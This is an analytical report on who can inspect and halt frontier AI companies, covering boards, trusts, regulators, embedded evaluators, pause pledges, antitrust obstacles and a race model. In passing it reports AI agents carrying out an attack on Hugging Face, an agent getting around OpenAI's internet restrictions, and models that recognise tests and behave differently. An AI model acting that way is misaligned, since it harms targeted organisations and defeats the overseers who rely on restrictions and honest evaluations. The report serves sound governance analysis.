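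Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but it had no vote on the board. Within three days of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

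The directors could legally stop Altman from running OpenAI, but they could not stop him and his staff from doing the same work at Microsoft. In the credibility condition, s was low because a block was likely to fail, and c was high because a block could destroy the company. According to the employees' letter, the directors had said that destroying the company would be consistent with its mission. But destroying it would not have restrained anyone if the work had moved to Microsoft. The employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

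These events are a poor test of whether a board could halt a dangerous project. A law firm's review for OpenAI later concluded that worries about safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. The directors also saw little of what the company did. One of them, Helen Toner, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

### What overseers can see and stop

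The table below compares OpenAI's old board with seven other overseers. They include OpenAI's current safety committee, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and the trust that can choose most directors of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The European Commission and the US Commerce Department oversee companies from outside. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has staff inside Anthropic. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire external auditors.

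| Overseer | What it can see | What it can stop | What stopping may cost it | What the company can block in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | What managers told it | The chief executive | The whole company | Staff could leave and take the work with them |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Internal safety and security work | Releases | Part of the foundation's wealth | Managers can delay or limit information |
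| Delaware and California attorneys general | What OpenAI must report | Breaches of their conditions, through the courts | A long lawsuit | OpenAI can contest the case or invest elsewhere |
| Anthropic's trust | What the company and its directors report | Nothing directly, but it can change the board | A conflict with shareholders | A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust |
| European Commission | Documents and, if necessary, the model | Sales in the EU | Europeans lose a useful product | The company can keep its models out of Europe |
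| US Commerce Department | What companies and other agencies tell it | Foreigners' access to a model | Lost sales for an American company | The company can go to court or refuse to supply the government |
| METR | Much of what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Nothing | Future access, if it publishes criticism | Anthropic can limit access and request redactions |
| Auditors under the White House accord | What their contracts allow | Nothing | Future business | The company can change auditors |

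### A committee that can halt releases

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to reorganise so that it could raise money more easily. Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it has its headquarters, could have gone to court to protect the nonprofit's assets. That October the two states' attorneys general agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can order precautions or halt a release. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits.

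The old board restrained the company mainly through its power to dismiss the chief executive. The committee can stop a single product without removing anyone, so it has less reason to fear a walkout. But a halt could still be expensive for the foundation, which received about a quarter of the company's shares, then worth some $130 billion, so nearly all its wealth depends on the business it may have to restrain. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, although the committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, does not.

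The power to halt releases would not have prevented the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 95 per cent of the roughly 1,200 agents involved ran a research model that OpenAI had never released.

### The trust behind Anthropic's board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special shares that let it choose a majority of the company's directors. The trustees own no stake in Anthropic, so they lose no money if the company forgoes a sale. But the trust cannot halt a training run or a release by itself. It would have to appoint directors who were willing to overrule or dismiss the managers, and those directors could face the threat of a staff walkout, as OpenAI's board did.

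Shareholders can also bypass the trustees. Anthropic said in its 2023 description of the trust that a large enough supermajority could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees are therefore like a Roman tribune whom the tribes could vote out. Anthropic's share sale on 19 November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), and gave many more investors an interest in the company's profits. No public dispute has yet tested the trust.

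### Powers in Brussels and Washington

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

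A company can respond by keeping its best models out of Europe. Meta did so in 2024 with a model that could process images, and blamed uncertainty over European rules. This deprives Europeans of a product but does not stop the company from developing it elsewhere. The Commission also has little power over a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories in California, for example to automate research.

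The US government can act much faster. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026) reports that Fable 5 had been public for only three days. According to Fortune (2026), the ban also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

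Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown, but Anthropic said it had to cut off everyone to be sure of complying. The ban reached every customer because the company could not separate its users by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A company that builds such checks would lose less from the next order, so the government could target its orders more precisely but would have less leverage over the company.

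Anthropic believed the order was based on a misunderstanding. It also argued, as the British broadcaster LBC reported, that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". If so, the government can use this power against one company, but using it consistently would be very disruptive. The order also did not forbid Anthropic from training new models, and the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

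Anthropic has some blocking power over the government because it can refuse to supply models for particular uses. In March 2026 the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to drop limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

### Evaluators who can inspect but not stop

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with much the same access as an employee. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can have some details redacted, such as customer data and parts of a model's design, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according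 to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need this access because tests of a finished model come too late. A model may already have caused harm while the company used it internally, as in the Hugging Face incident. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the incident supports its argument.

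METR can see a great deal but has no power to stop a project. Its reports have an effect only if a board, a regulator or customers act on them. In the model from the beginning of this report, inspection raises d, the chance of noticing an advance, without raising s, the chance of stopping it. If evaluators noticed every unsafe project but their warnings persuaded someone to stop only one in five, ds would be 0.2, far below the 0.67 needed for deterrence in the first example.

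Companies also control who inspects them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and rules out evaluators who own the company's shares. But Anthropic also employs the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. An auditor with such a contract has more to lose from a harsh report than METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models, needs the company's permission to publish.

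The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. This trade-off between giving outsiders access and protecting secrets is a smaller version of the one Coe and Vaynman found in arms control.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump published on 29 September 2026, also focuses on inspection. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed on deadlines on 3 December. They are to hire external auditors and set up internal monitoring teams by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027,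 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and a committee of each company's board is to have met to review compliance. The auditors cannot halt a project, so that decision remains with the company.

### Promises to pause

No AI company had publicly announced a veto over a rival's training or releases by early December 2026. Some companies can block others by withholding supplies. Google competes with Anthropic but also provides much of its computing power, so it could slow Anthropic by refusing to renew their contracts. Anthropic could respond only by taking its business elsewhere.

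Without a mutual veto, companies have relied on promises about their own behaviour. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), makes an unusual promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if that rival comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified.

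Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it replaced this pledge with a weaker one, under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In June it said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic's reason for this condition, as Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, is that a company that stopped alone would merely let another take the lead.

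A conditional promise protects a company from being the only one to hold back, which is the risk in the stag hunt. But if every company waits for proof that the others have stopped, none of them will stop. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, says Anthropic's June promise "never has to be kept" because at least one rival would always refuse.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that competitive pressure discourages each company from slowing down alone. OpenAI's staff had shown in 2023 that employees can block a decision by threatening to leave, but the signatories did not threaten to do so.

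### Did rivals match the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks that summer in response to the Hugging Face attack. Altman said the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Both pauses followed incidents at OpenAI, so its rivals could treat them as repairs to one company's systems rather than an invitation to slow down.

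On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace across the industry. Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Every leading company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first.

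*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that leaders of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators, according to *We must slow the pace* (Financial Express). But nobody promised to delay a particular model. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) observed that AI companies could in theory slow down at any time, but competition, the hope of profit and opposition from Trump stood in the way. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's essay.

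Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic finally announced a delay of its own on 30 November. It had put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of development, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. It also stopped doing research on more capable successors with any new frontier-advancing model during that model's first 14 days, although safety work could continue.

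*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would lose almost half its lead. UA.News reports that smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time, so the actual loss may be smaller.

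Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so nobody can confirm the delay. But Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in a prospectus filed in October, where a false statement would have exposed it to lawsuits. METR's staff may be able to check when the training starts. If so, embedded evaluators could help make a pause credible to rivals.

There is little sign that rivals matched the delay. A few hours after Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass humans, but UA.News mentions no similar pause at OpenAI. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), on the website Freedom Bunker, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google finished those models before it could have reacted to the announcement, so they do not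 show how it will respond. So far, OpenAI has matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, which takes much less time than delaying a model.

### Why antitrust law discourages joint restraint

AI companies that agree to slow development together may break the law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause could look like an agreement to limit output.

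In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe four ways to make developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead compares the legal risks.

| Arrangement | Why a developer pauses | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Joint agreement | It has promised its competitors | High, because a court might condemn it automatically |
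| Shared auditor | It has a contract with an auditor that tests several developers | Lower than for a joint agreement, but still significant |
| Legal requirement | The law demands it | Very low |

Felstead finds that what would make a joint pause work also makes it legally dangerous. Commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would reassure each company about its rivals, but they would also prove that an agreement existed. Courts may not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

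Antitrust law lets courts, regulators and even customers block a rule that rivals might make for themselves. Like a veto over rules, it leaves each company free to act on its own when there is no agreement.

Four consumers tried to use the law in this way on 18 September 2026. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs relied on public statements and press reports, not internal documents. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and are asking for an injunction and three times their losses. The case may fail because endorsing a slower pace is not the same as agreeing to one, but it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage clearer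 promises.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The administration later called the large AI companies' bid for an exemption "moat-digging," according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller companies also fear a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

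OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver. Antitrust experts also pointed out that US authorities already allow companies to share information about cybersecurity. These claims are compatible with Amodei's request, because sharing a warning about a dangerous model is different from agreeing to train the next one more slowly. According to Holland & Knight, existing law only partly protects pacing agreements.

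In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead suggested that the authorities could promise to weigh the benefits of safety research in good faith. He thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the pace of AI development. Freedom Bunker reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and that a government agency could extend this period. According to UA.News, a regulator could also ban a model if tests showed it was too dangerous.

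### Why companies may want common rules

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago, with Mattias Polborn of Vanderbilt University, modelled a race between companies to build human-level AI. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarises their finding that when more companies compete, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. The companies may keep racing even when they all expect to end up worse off, as in Tan's "suicide region" for states.

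A much simpler, hypothetical example has the same features. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending on speed. If the winner spent a fraction x of its resources on speed, its AI causes a catastrophe with probability x. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner, while a catastrophe costs every company 1, including any that left the race. With n companies, each does best to choose

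x = (n − 1)/(3n − 1)

if the others do the same.

| Companies | Spending on speed and risk of catastrophe | Average value of racing | Average value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 | −0.27 |

With five companies racing, each can expect to lose 0.14, but a company that quit would lose 0.27 because the other four would keep racing.

In the Chicago model, a company can also slow its rivals by credibly committing to slow down itself. If one of two companies commits to spending only 10 per cent on speed, the other does best to cut its own spending on speed from 20 to about 15.5 per cent, because it no longer has to race as hard. The risk of catastrophe falls from 20 to 13 per cent. The cautious company wins less often, but its average payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.22.

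If the rival doesn't believe the promise and keeps spending 20 per cent on speed, the cautious company gets only 0.13. A company that pauses in a way outsiders cannot verify may therefore lose its lead without slowing anyone else.

A rule that held both companies to 10 per cent would be worth 0.35 to each, far more than the unregulated race. But the rival would get more, 0.38, if the cautious company alone held back. A company that has already slowed down therefore has the most to gain from a common rule. This fits Anthropic's decision to announce a delay and call for legislation in the same essay.

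Bueno de Mesquita notes that a company may support industry-wide rules partly out of self-interest, because common rules relieve it of the pressure to keep up. Critics suspect a different kind of self-interest. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, argued that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules. The Chicago model cannot settle this dispute. In the model, fewer competitors make the race safer, so a rule that kept newcomers out could both reduce risk and enrich established companies.

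Amodei's proposals are some evidence against the critics. Thezvi's quotations from the November essay show that he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm even if they comply with the new rules. Neither would help an established company that only wanted protection from competitors.

The Chicago researchers also question whether limiting access to computing power always makes AI safer. When only a few companies compete, extra resources may let them spend more on safety as well as speed. A publicly funded project that put safety first could encourage private companies to slow down. These results come from a working paper and depend on its assumptions, especially that companies see enormous value in being first.
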